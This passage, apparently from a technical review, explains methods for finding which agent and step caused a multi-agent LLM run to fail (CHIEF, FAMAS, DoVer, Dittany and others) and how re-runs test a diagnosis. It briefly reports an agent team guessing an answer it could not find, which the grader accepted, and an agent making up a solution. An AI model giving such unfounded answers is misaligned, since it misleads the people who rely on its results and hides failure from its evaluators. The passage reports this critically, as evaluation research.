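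Doubtful labels also lower the scores. Among the GAIA runs whose labels Ma and colleagues had reviewed, GPT-4o found the labelled step in 44% of the 15 runs with clear labels and 24% of the 14 with uncertain ones. GPT-5 found it in 53% and 7%, respectively. But the runs with clear labels may also be easier, because in five of them the labelled step is a blocked model call, which leaves an obvious error in the log.

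### What a full trace adds

A judge that reads an output-only trace has to guess what each agent knew. Chen and colleagues removed information from the traces in TraceElephant to measure how much a full trace helps. Their judge was GPT-4o, which had access to the correct answers and tools for listing all the outputs and opening individual steps. The scores are averages for Magentic-One, Captain-Agent and SWE-Agent.

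| What the judge could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and a description of the system | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and each agent's inputs | 57% | 23% |
| All three | 66% | 30% |

Providing a description of the system, including the agents' instructions, tools and program code, raised step accuracy by two points. Providing the agents' inputs raised it by six, and providing both raised it by 13. One plausible reason is that an input is easier to judge when the reader also knows what the agent was supposed to do with it.

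On the Magentic-One runs alone, the judge with tools named the correct agent 67.0% of the time and the correct step 30.8% of the time. When it wasn't given the correct answers, its accuracy was 61.5% for the agent and 26.4% for the step. Letting the judge re-run part of a failed task raised step accuracy slightly, to 33.0%.

On TraceElephant, all-at-once prompting identified the responsible step more accurately than step-by-step prompting, 25.2% to 20.9%, the reverse of the Who&When result. Chen and colleagues think the step-by-step prompts became too long for the model. Numbering probably matters too, because every record in TraceElephant has a step number.

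The judge named the correct step for 8% of early failures on Magentic-One and 52% of late ones, which often leave an error message or conflicting evidence nearby.

The 52% covers runs in which the failure really was late, so it does not mean that a judge is reliable whenever it names a late step. A judge that habitually named late steps would also score well on those runs, but it would score badly on the rest, and many of its late verdicts would be wrong.

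### Tracing errors through a graph

A trace lists events in order, but a step may depend on one that happened twenty turns earlier. Some later methods therefore turn the trace into a graph, with links between steps that depend on each other, and follow the links back to the source of the error. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, present one called CHIEF. It works in five stages, all of which use a language model:

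1. It divides the run into subtasks, with two similar benchmark questions and their human-written solutions as examples.
2. For each agent in each subtask, it extracts what the agent observed, thought, did and obtained. It then links the subtasks, agents and steps that depend on one another.
3. It writes a checklist for each subtask, covering the goal, what must already be in place, the evidence to check and the conditions for success.
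4. Starting from the last subtask, it compares the results with the checklists. It narrows the search from the subtasks that fail to the agents involved, and then to their steps.
5. It drops suspects whose errors came from an earlier step, and errors that the team later corrected.

In the swimming pool run, the checklist for reading the timetable might require opening times from the Sunday column. WebSurfer's report at step 9 would fail that check. The Orchestrator's question at step 8 was clear, so the error did not come from the instruction. CHIEF would therefore probably name WebSurfer at step 9.

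CHIEF also has a rule for loops. The planner is responsible if it keeps giving essentially the same instruction despite repeated errors, and the specialist is responsible if it still fails when the planner tries different approaches. Under this rule, the Orchestrator would be responsible for the loop in the DVD run, but the annotators chose WebSurfer.

With DeepSeek-V3.2 as its model, CHIEF named the right agent in 77.6% of the Magentic-One runs in Who&When and the right step in 29.3%. When CHIEF wasn't given the correct answers, its agent accuracy fell to 72.4% and its step accuracy stayed the same. It used about 55,000 tokens per run. With GPT-5.2 set to medium reasoning effort, it scored 69.0% for agents and 24.1% for steps.

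The graph alone did not produce these results. When the researchers gave a judge the graph without the checklists or the final screening, its step accuracy was 19.0%, but its agent accuracy was 37.9%, lower than that of a judge reading the plain trace. They suggest that the extra structure overwhelmed the model. The results also call for caution because the example solutions come from GAIA and AssistantBench, the same benchmarks as the test runs. The researchers excluded the solution to the task being judged, but a developer working on a different kind of task would not have such a collection.

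DCFA, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, also builds a graph, but it starts from small deviations such as an incomplete search result. It links one step to a later one only if a language model judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. The model uses the graph to propose a decisive error. DCFA then estimates how much correcting each neighbouring step, in both directions, would improve the outcome.

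One example is a Magentic-One run in which the team had to find the character missing from a program in Unlambda, a programming language. At step 8, WebSurfer returned incomplete definitions of the language's operators, and at step 9 the Orchestrator passed them on without checking them. At step 12 the Assistant made up a solution, and the team answered "k" when the correct answer was a backtick. DCFA chose step 12 because correcting it improved the predicted outcome most. If blame goes to the earliest step whose correction would have been enough for the team to succeed, the answer could be step 8, provided the team would have solved the task with complete definitions.

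DCFA's step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs ranged from 15.5% to 24.1% across six models, with GPT-5 scoring highest. Ma and colleagues got 23.6%, almost the same as that top score, from one call to GPT-4o with numbered steps. In DCFA's own tests, the all-at-once baseline with GPT-5 reached only 3.45%, so part of DCFA's apparent advantage probably comes from comparison with a weak prompt. DCFA also took about 300 seconds per run, averaged over all of Who&When, compared with 15 seconds for all-at-once.

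### Training a model to find the step

Another approach is to train a model on failed runs with known errors. AgenTracer gets its training labels by correcting steps and re-running the task, then trains an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct verdicts. According to Wang, Wu and colleagues, the model's accuracy on the Magentic-One runs was 69.1% for the agent and 20.7% for the step.

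Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, use a much smaller system that does not write any text. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters converts each step, and the name of the agent that took it, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A small neural network reads the sequence forwards and backwards, compares every step with every other, and gives each one an error score. The final score for step t in a trace of n steps is

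score(t) = e(t) + βΔ(t) − γ(t − 1)/(n − 1)

Here e(t) is the network's estimate, and Δ(t) measures how abruptly its representation of the run changes around step t. The last term is a penalty that grows from zero at the first step to γ at the last. The method selects the step with the highest final score as the responsible one.

The penalty makes the system favour early steps. For Magentic-One, the researchers set β to 0.1 and γ to 0.75, and removing the penalty lowered step accuracy from 23.0% to 20.1%. The penalty may help because errors start early, or because the annotators tended to label the first visible problem. A test against the same labels cannot distinguish between these explanations.

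Labelled failures are scarce, so a language model wrote most of StepFinder's training data. Given a real failed run, the model produced other failed runs for the same task, each with a different error, and recorded where it had put it. This gave 2,604 training traces for the Magentic-One test. These generated failures may be simpler than real ones, in which agents go off task, repeat themselves and partly recover. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* instead learns from failed runs in which nobody has marked the faulty step.

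StepFinder's 23.0% also depends on settings that the researchers chose separately for the Magentic-One and CaptainAgent runs. They appear to have chosen these settings by their results on the benchmark itself, which would inflate the score somewhat. On long logs, StepFinder was only slightly faster than the all-at-once method, taking 3.56 seconds for a Magentic-One run compared with 3.92, though it needs only a cheap model. On the short CaptainAgent logs, it was nearly five times as fast.

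### Comparing repeated runs

FAMAS, by Ge and colleagues (2025), adapts spectrum analysis, a software debugging technique. A programmer runs a faulty program many times and notes which lines of code it uses each time. Lines that appear mostly in failed runs are suspicious. FAMAS applies this to agents by repeating the failed task and comparing what the agents did in each run.

Suppose the team attempts the swimming pool task 20 times and succeeds in 10. It opens the timetable in all 20 runs, so that step doesn't explain why some runs fail. It reads the times with the headings out of view in nine of the failed runs and one of the successful ones, so that step is the most likely cause of the failures.

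Wang, Wu and colleagues report that FAMAS correctly named the responsible agent in 62.1% of the Magentic-One runs and the responsible step in 41.4%. Its step score was well above CHIEF's, which they attribute to the longer traces providing more data for its statistical analysis. On the short CaptainAgent runs, FAMAS scored 23.8% for the step, compared with CHIEF's 52.0%.

Because it relies on repeated runs, FAMAS used about 432,000 tokens per failure, nearly eight times as many as CHIEF. The websites also have to behave much as they did the first time. A mistake that the team makes in every run would not stand out, which is also true of Shen and colleagues' measure of responsibility.

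### Which method is best?

The table gives scores on Who&When's 58 Magentic-One runs. The AgenTracer and FAMAS figures are those that Wang, Wu and colleagues list.

| Method | Right agent | Right step | Runs with the right step | Correct answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, original prompt, GPT-4o | 55.2% | 5.3% | 3 | Yes |
| All at once, numbers and guidelines, GPT-4o | 59.2% | 23.6% | 14 | Yes |
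| AgenTracer | 69.1% | 20.7% | 12 | Yes |
| StepFinder | no figure | 23.0% | 13 | No |
| DCFA, GPT-5 | no figure | 24.1% | 14 | Yes |
| CHIEF, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77.6% | 29.3% | 17 | Yes |
| FAMAS | 62.1% | 41.4% | 24 | Yes |

CHIEF has the highest agent score in the table and FAMAS has the highest step score. But with only 58 runs, each step score near 25% or 30% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. CHIEF beats a single call with numbered steps by three runs in step accuracy. Its lead in agent accuracy is about 11 runs, which is better evidence that the extra work helps.

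Some of the published scores may not be reproducible. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce AgenTracer, FAMAS, ECHO and one other method, none of which had code they could run, and could not match the published results. Wang, Wu and colleagues list a step accuracy of 28.1% for ECHO, which combines the verdicts of several judges. When Wang, Wang and colleagues rebuilt ECHO from its description, it scored between 13.8% and 20.7%, depending on the model.

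Other studies use different settings, so their figures do not belong in the same table:

- *BLADE* (2026) withholds the correct answer from every method. This is closer to real use, where a developer may know only that a user was unhappy with the result.
- *DeFA* (2026) combines the Magentic-One and CaptainAgent runs. The CaptainAgent logs are much shorter, so the combined score is higher. CHIEF's step accuracy would rise from 29% to about 45% if one counted it this way.
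- *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) has the judge choose only a step and then looks up which agent acted there. The Orchestrator and the specialists mostly alternate, so a judge that is off by one step may also get the wrong agent. In the all-at-once method the judge names the agent separately, and a miscount does no harm to its agent score.

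The best result may already be higher than the table shows. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) presents EMFA, which models how errors pass from step to step. In the paper's comparison, EMFA was the most accurate method on the Magentic-One runs, both at naming the agent and at naming the step, ahead of CHIEF.

Newer judge models have improved the simple methods less than one might expect. *ReCast* tested the step-by-step method on the Magentic-One runs with three models from 2026. Qwen3.5-27B found the right step in 17.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Luna in 19.0% and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 21.3%. These scores are at least twice GPT-4o's with the same method, but no better than its score with numbered steps. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better, though uncertain labels would limit even a perfect judge's score.

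## Does correcting the blamed step repair the run?

Correcting a suspected step repairs some failed runs but not most. In a 2026 experiment on Magentic-One, one edit at a suspicious step rescued 19% of failed runs, while repeating the whole task up to three times without an edit rescued 9%. Researchers can use tests like this to check a diagnosis without relying on human labels, which are often uncertain. However, a team of agents sometimes succeeds on a second attempt anyway, so it is hard to show that the edit made the difference.

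### How DoVer tests a diagnosis

Ma and colleagues built DoVer, short for "do, then verify", after finding that many of the Who&When labels were doubtful. DoVer treats each diagnosis as a hypothesis and tests it by changing the run:

1. A language model reads the trace and marks every step at which the Orchestrator made or replaced a plan. These steps divide the run into trials.
2. For each trial, the model names a suspected agent and step and gives a reason.
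3. The model turns the diagnosis into one small edit. It can rewrite part of the task ledger, including the plan, or an instruction from the Orchestrator to a specialist.
4. The software restores the team to its state just before the suspected step, makes the edit and lets the team continue. Everything before that step stays the same. DoVer repeats this three times for each edit.
5. A judge model compares the new runs with the old one. It checks whether the agents carried out the edit and, if the task still failed, whether they got further than before.

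The judge model measures progress on GAIA tasks using up to five milestones taken from a human solution. If the original run reached one of five milestones and the edited run reached two, progress is 20%.

A diagnosis counts as confirmed if at least two of the three re-runs succeed. If fewer succeed but the agents carried out the edit in at least two re-runs, the diagnosis is partly confirmed if those runs advanced by about one milestone and refuted if they did not. The remaining diagnoses are inconclusive, usually because the agents didn't carry out the edit.

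The model that writes the edits receives the task's correct answer and an instruction not to reveal it. Its edits could still steer the team towards the right source. A developer who knows only that a user was unhappy couldn't give the model that answer.

### The astronomy picture, repaired

One of the tasks asked for the architects of a landmark in Chicago, with a picture in NASA's archive as a clue. The team had got stuck searching for the picture in a calendar with no year filter. The Who&When log did not hold enough information to restore the agents, so Ma and colleagues ran the task again and worked from a new failed run.

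In the new run's first trial, WebSurfer scrolled through the archive and kept missing the entries for the first week of August 2015. DoVer blamed this aimless scrolling. In its edit, it told the team to search the archive directly, restrict the dates to 1–7 August 2015, and look for phrases such as "city lights" and "horizon". The team found a picture of the city of Marquette and went from that to the explorer Jacques Marquette, the Marquette Building in Chicago and its architects, Holabird & Roche. The team gave the correct answer, "Holabird".

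DoVer was less successful with a question about the arrival time of a Tri-Rail train in Florida. Its diagnosis was that WebSurfer had failed to find a data file, but WebSurfer had already opened it. DoVer's edit instructed WebSurfer to open the file. WebSurfer did so, the run failed again, and DoVer classified the diagnosis as refuted.

A wrong answer after correcting the blamed step refutes the diagnosis only if the run had no other serious mistake. In the swimming pool run, WebSurfer did read the wrong column, but correcting that alone would still give a wrong answer, because no agent checked for step-free access.

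### Results on Magentic-One

Ma and colleagues used GPT-4o to run the agents and write the edits, and GPT-5 to judge progress. They tested the tasks from Who&When and another 45 from GAIA's easiest level.

| Result | AssistantBench tasks | GAIA tasks in Who&When | Other easy GAIA tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials edited | 72 | 99 | 63 |
| Re-runs that succeeded | 17.6% | 17.6% | 27.5% |
| Average progress | 0% | 8.8% | 15.7% |
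| Diagnoses confirmed | 15.3% | 16.2% | 34.9% |
| Partly confirmed | 4.2% | 5.1% | 12.7% |
| Refuted | 13.9% | 21.2% | 23.8% |
| Inconclusive | 66.7% | 57.6% | 28.6% |

DoVer turned about 18% to 28% of failed trials into successes, and confirmed or refuted about 30% to 60% of its diagnoses. The success rate is a share of re-runs, not of tasks. The average GAIA task from Who&When had four edited trials with three re-runs each, which gave DoVer 12 chances to succeed, so it probably solved more than 17.6% of these tasks at least once.

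In a second framework, AG2, DoVer succeeded in 49% of re-runs on school mathematics problems. The AG2 agents had solved about 91% of these problems on the first attempt, so many of their failures may have been chance errors that a second attempt without any correction would also have fixed.

Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two simpler methods on the 26 failed GAIA runs from the Who&When tasks. In one, a model criticised the final answer and wrote a new one. In the other, the team received the criticism as a message and worked for one more round. Neither method rescued any of the runs. Ma and colleagues conclude that feedback at the end comes too late to redirect a long run. However, neither method lets the team retry the task from an earlier point, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the edit from that of retrying.

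Some re-runs also succeeded when weaker models wrote the edits. On the same GAIA tasks, the success rate was 11.3% with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and 16.9% with the larger Qwen3-32B. The difference suggests that better edits help, but there were no re-runs without edits for comparison, so it is unclear how much of either rate came from the edits.

### Why a successful edit may not identify the culprit

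DoVer edits only the Orchestrator's plans and instructions, even when it blames a specialist. In the astronomy run, it blamed WebSurfer's scrolling and then gave the team a better search strategy. The team reached the answer with the clearer strategy, but this leaves two explanations for the original failure: the Orchestrator's instruction was at fault, or the instruction was adequate and WebSurfer followed it badly.

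The same problem would arise if a developer rewrote the Orchestrator's clear question at step 8 of the swimming pool run to ask for column headings and step-free access. That edit could compensate for both the incomplete plan and WebSurfer's misreading.

An edited instruction also can't give a specialist an ability it lacks. In one run, the team had to find a paper linked at the bottom of an article. DoVer instructed WebSurfer to jump to the bottom of the page, but WebSurfer had no tool for that, so it scrolled down one screen and never reached the link. The strategy was right, but DoVer could only classify the result as inconclusive.

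Ma and colleagues found two recurring problems with WebSurfer in the inconclusive GAIA runs. It couldn't jump to the bottom of a page or process PDFs properly. After they added a scrolling tool and changed the PDF handling, DoVer's edits could solve three of the inconclusive tasks, including the one with the linked paper. Another appears to be the task on which three groups of researchers had reached different verdicts, the search for a paper from July 2020. This may be the study's most useful result for developers, because a failed edit showed which tool to build.

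### Why one successful re-run is weak evidence

The agents' output and the websites they visit vary between runs, so an edited run can succeed for reasons unrelated to the edit. A success is weaker evidence that the edit repaired the run if the team would often have succeeded from the same point without it.

The table shows how often an edit with no effect would still pass DoVer's test of two successes in three re-runs, and how often at least one of four such edits would pass. These rates hold if every re-run has the same, independent chance of success.

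| Chance of success without an edit | One useless edit passes | At least one of four passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 62.2% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 93.8% |

If the team almost always fails a task, two successes in three runs after an edit are good evidence that the edit helped. But if the team already succeeds 30% of the time, a developer who tests four useless edits, one per trial, will probably see at least one appear to work.

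A fair test therefore needs two sets of re-runs from the same point, one with the edited message and one with the original:

effect of the edit = success rate with the edit − success rate without it

Suppose the developer continues the swimming pool run 20 times with the new question at step 8, and the team succeeds 12 times. With the original question, it succeeds six times out of 20, because WebSurfer sometimes scrolls back up and the Orchestrator sometimes checks access. The estimated effect is 60% − 30% = 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 29 points. The edit probably helped, but its effect could be tiny or very large. With 100 re-runs for each question and the same success rates, the margin would shrink to about 13 points.

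In DoVer, Ma and colleagues ran each edit three times "to reduce the impact of execution randomness", but they did not include a control in which the runs continued from the same points without an edit.

Their data contain a rough substitute. All 57 Who&When tasks they used had already failed once. When they ran each task again to collect new traces, before making any edits, the agents succeeded on five of them (9%). The edited re-runs succeeded about twice as often, and on harder tasks, since only tasks that had failed twice were edited. This suggests that the edits helped. But with so few tasks, the true success rate for a plain repeat could be anywhere from about 4% to 19%, and the original runs may have used a different version of the software or model.

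### A test with unedited re-runs

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) supply much of the missing comparison in *Repair or Resample?*. They gave 200 web tasks from AssistantBench and a hard version of WebArena to teams built with three frameworks. The later AutoGen version of Magentic-One, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, failed 181 of the tasks. The researchers then tried several ways to rescue those runs.

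| Method | Attempts allowed | Runs rescued, of 181 |
|---|---|---|
| Edit at the last step | 1 | 3 (1.7%) |
| Edit at a random step | 1 | 7 (3.9%) |
| Full re-run with a critic's advice | 3 | 8 (4.4%) |
| Full re-run after reflecting on the failed answer | 3 | 11 (6.1%) |
| Full re-run with no changes | 3 | 16 (8.8%) |
| Edit at a suspicious step | 1 | 34 (18.8%) |

Software rules and a judge model check each completed step for four symptoms: breaking one of the task's conditions, repeating work without progress, ignoring an unresolved problem, and taking an action that conflicts with the plan or the result. When the judge's suspicion score for a step passes a threshold, the system restores the run to that point and adds an instruction suited to the symptom. For repeated work, the instruction is to take an action that makes progress.

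The random edits are the closest to a placebo because they also restored part of the run and gave the team one new chance, but used no evidence about what had gone wrong. They rescued about 4% of runs, close to the 3% per attempt that the plain re-runs imply if the three attempts were independent. The edits at suspicious steps rescued runs at nearly five times the rate of the random ones, a far larger difference than chance would explain.

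The experiment doesn't show that choosing the right step made the difference, because the suspicious steps also received more specific advice, and Luan and colleagues did not test the location and the advice separately. The method also didn't have to find the original cause, since it reacted to a visible symptom that could be the result of an earlier mistake. More than 80% of the runs still failed, so even good advice at a sensible point usually wasn't enough.

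Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs from the three frameworks three times each. The agent teams failed in 85 of the 162 repeats, even though the model's temperature, which controls random variation, was set to zero. A developer who saw only one success could easily have thought that the team could do the task reliably.

A correct answer may not mean that the team did the work. In one task, a team built with CrewAI had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. It failed because it could not extract the weather records. In a plain re-run it still lacked the records, but it guessed 30% from general historical patterns, and the grader accepted the answer. A test that checks only the final answer would count this as a repair.

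Keeping the early part of a run fixed reduces the variation, but often not by much. When the researchers replayed runs up to the steps that human annotators had marked, 71% of the runs had only two or three recorded events to preserve, so most of each run was new. The same failure recurred in 81% of replays, compared with 68% of full re-runs, and the difference was larger when there was more to preserve. An early edit is therefore harder to assess than a late one, because it leaves more of the outcome to chance.

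Subtracting Luan and colleagues' figures from DoVer's would not give DoVer's true effect, because the tasks, models and numbers of attempts all differ.

### Watching only the next few steps

Chen and colleagues use re-runs to improve a diagnosis, not to repair the run. A judge model picks up to three suspect steps from a TraceElephant trace and states what each should have produced. For each suspect, the software replays the run, changes the input to that step, and checks only the next three steps for the expected result. Checking more steps would let in more unrelated variation, and one correction might not save the run because many runs fail for several reasons.

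This improves the judge's accuracy only slightly over reading alone. The judge found the labelled step in only two more of the 91 Magentic-One runs. The largest gain was on the coding agent SWE-Agent, where step accuracy rose from 29.6% to 34.1%.

Chen and colleagues measure success by agreement with the human labels, which may understate the benefit, because a re-run that correctly pointed to a different step would count as an error. They also didn't let the edited runs finish, so the study can't show that a correction would have made a run succeed.

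### Repairing the work without naming a culprit

*Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that repairs runs while they are still going. Before the run, Dittany works out what each part of the task must produce and what conditions the result must meet. It checks every result against these conditions and keeps those that pass. If a result fails but the agent had everything it needed, Dittany has the action corrected or repeated. If the agent lacked something it needed, Dittany adds new work or revises the remaining plan.

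In the researchers' example, a family of five wants a week's trip for at most $3,000. One agent finds lodging for $2,880 and transport for $720, and another combines them into a plan that costs $3,600. Each price is accurate, but the second agent has no lodging option that fits the budget, so asking it to try again would not help. Dittany keeps the route and the transport and orders a new search for lodging under $2,280. This finds a place for $1,980, which brings the trip to $2,700.

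Sun and colleagues tested Dittany on 9,000 tasks across 30 applications, all running on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Magentic-One was not among them.

| Set-up | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No repair | 58.0% |
| Correcting only the current action | 52.5% |
| Changing only the remaining plan | 69.2% |
| Both | 84.8% |

Correcting only the action that failed its check was worse than doing nothing. Sun and colleagues don't explain why, but false alarms may have disrupted work that was going well. The result is a reason not to assume that a repair belongs at the step where a fault appears. In the family's trip, the faulty total appeared when the second agent combined the prices, but the repair was to search for lodging again.

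Dittany completed 2,838 tasks that failed without it, but failed 431 that succeeded without it. Counting only the rescued tasks is therefore misleading. The net gain of 2,407 tasks is a better measure because chance successes and failures largely cancel out.

More than 60% of that gain came from six applications that usually failed without repair and almost always succeeded with it. One of them, a stock-analysis application, often left out a required measure of volatility, which Dittany could calculate from prices the agents had already collected. Magentic-One's tasks vary much more, so the same fix would seldom work for many of its failures. Dittany would probably help Magentic-One less, though Dittany's checks might well catch a forgotten condition such as step-free access.

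### Repairs by people

DoVer automates the editing and rerunning that developers can do by hand with AGDebugger, a tool presented in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025). AGDebugger saves every agent's state before each message, so a developer can go back to any message, edit it and let the team continue from there. DoVer uses an adapted version of the same software.

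Fourteen people used AGDebugger to diagnose and steer Magentic-One on two GAIA questions that it consistently failed. One was about the two presidential birthplaces that lie farthest apart, and the other was about how many at bats a certain Yankees player had in 1977. The failed runs were 90 and 71 messages long. Participants' edits mostly gave more detailed instructions, simplified an agent's task, or changed the plan.

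These edits resemble DoVer's and share their weakness as evidence about blame. Epperson and colleagues list "determining if edits had an effect" among the unsolved problems. Choosing questions that the team consistently failed helps, because a success on such a question is unlikely to be luck.

In Magentic-UI, people can correct the team before it fails. In Microsoft Research's test, the team scored 30.3% on GAIA when working alone, which served as the control, and 51.9% on the same tasks with help from a simulated user. The help came wherever the team asked for it, so the gain measures the value of assistance rather than the effect of correcting a particular agent's mistake.

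### What a developer has to record

A log of the agents' messages is enough to read about a failure but not to re-run it. To continue a run from the middle, the software has to restore every agent's context, tools and environment as they were at that point.

| What to save | Why a re-run needs it |
|---|---|
| Each model request and reply, in full | It restores exactly what each agent had read |
| Each tool call and its result, in order | The replay can return the old result instead of calling the tool again |
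| The agents' instructions, tools and program code | A later change to any of them could alter the outcome |
| The model's name, version and settings | A supplier may change the model behind the same name |
| The browser's state, files and any changes to websites | The continued run starts from them |
| The results of unedited re-runs | They show how often the team succeeds by chance |

Ma and colleagues added this kind of saving and restoring to AG2 with about a thousand lines of code, which took one engineer a few days. Their team of mathematics agents was an easy case because it had no browser or other persistent environment to restore.

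Luan and colleagues instead use software that starts the team afresh and feeds it the recorded replies. Each time an agent calls a model or a tool, the software compares the request with the original. It returns the recorded result if the two match and stops the replay if they differ. This guards against the common mistake of believing a run has been restored when it has already diverged from the original.

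Neither approach can restore the outside world. Suppose WebSurfer posted a comment on a forum at step 12, and a developer wants to edit step 20. The replay can return the recorded confirmation but does not post the comment again. If the forum has been reset since then, WebSurfer may look for the comment at step 21 and find nothing. The developer then has to restore a saved copy of the forum or repost the comment, which is possible on WebArena's self-hosted sites but often not on live ones.

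Reading from a live site can also cause problems. In one of the runs that Luan and colleagues replayed, Wikipedia had answered a request in the original run but refused it during the replay because it had received too many requests. To keep such changes from distorting the comparison, a developer should alternate between running the edited and unedited versions over the same period, so that websites behave roughly the same way for both.
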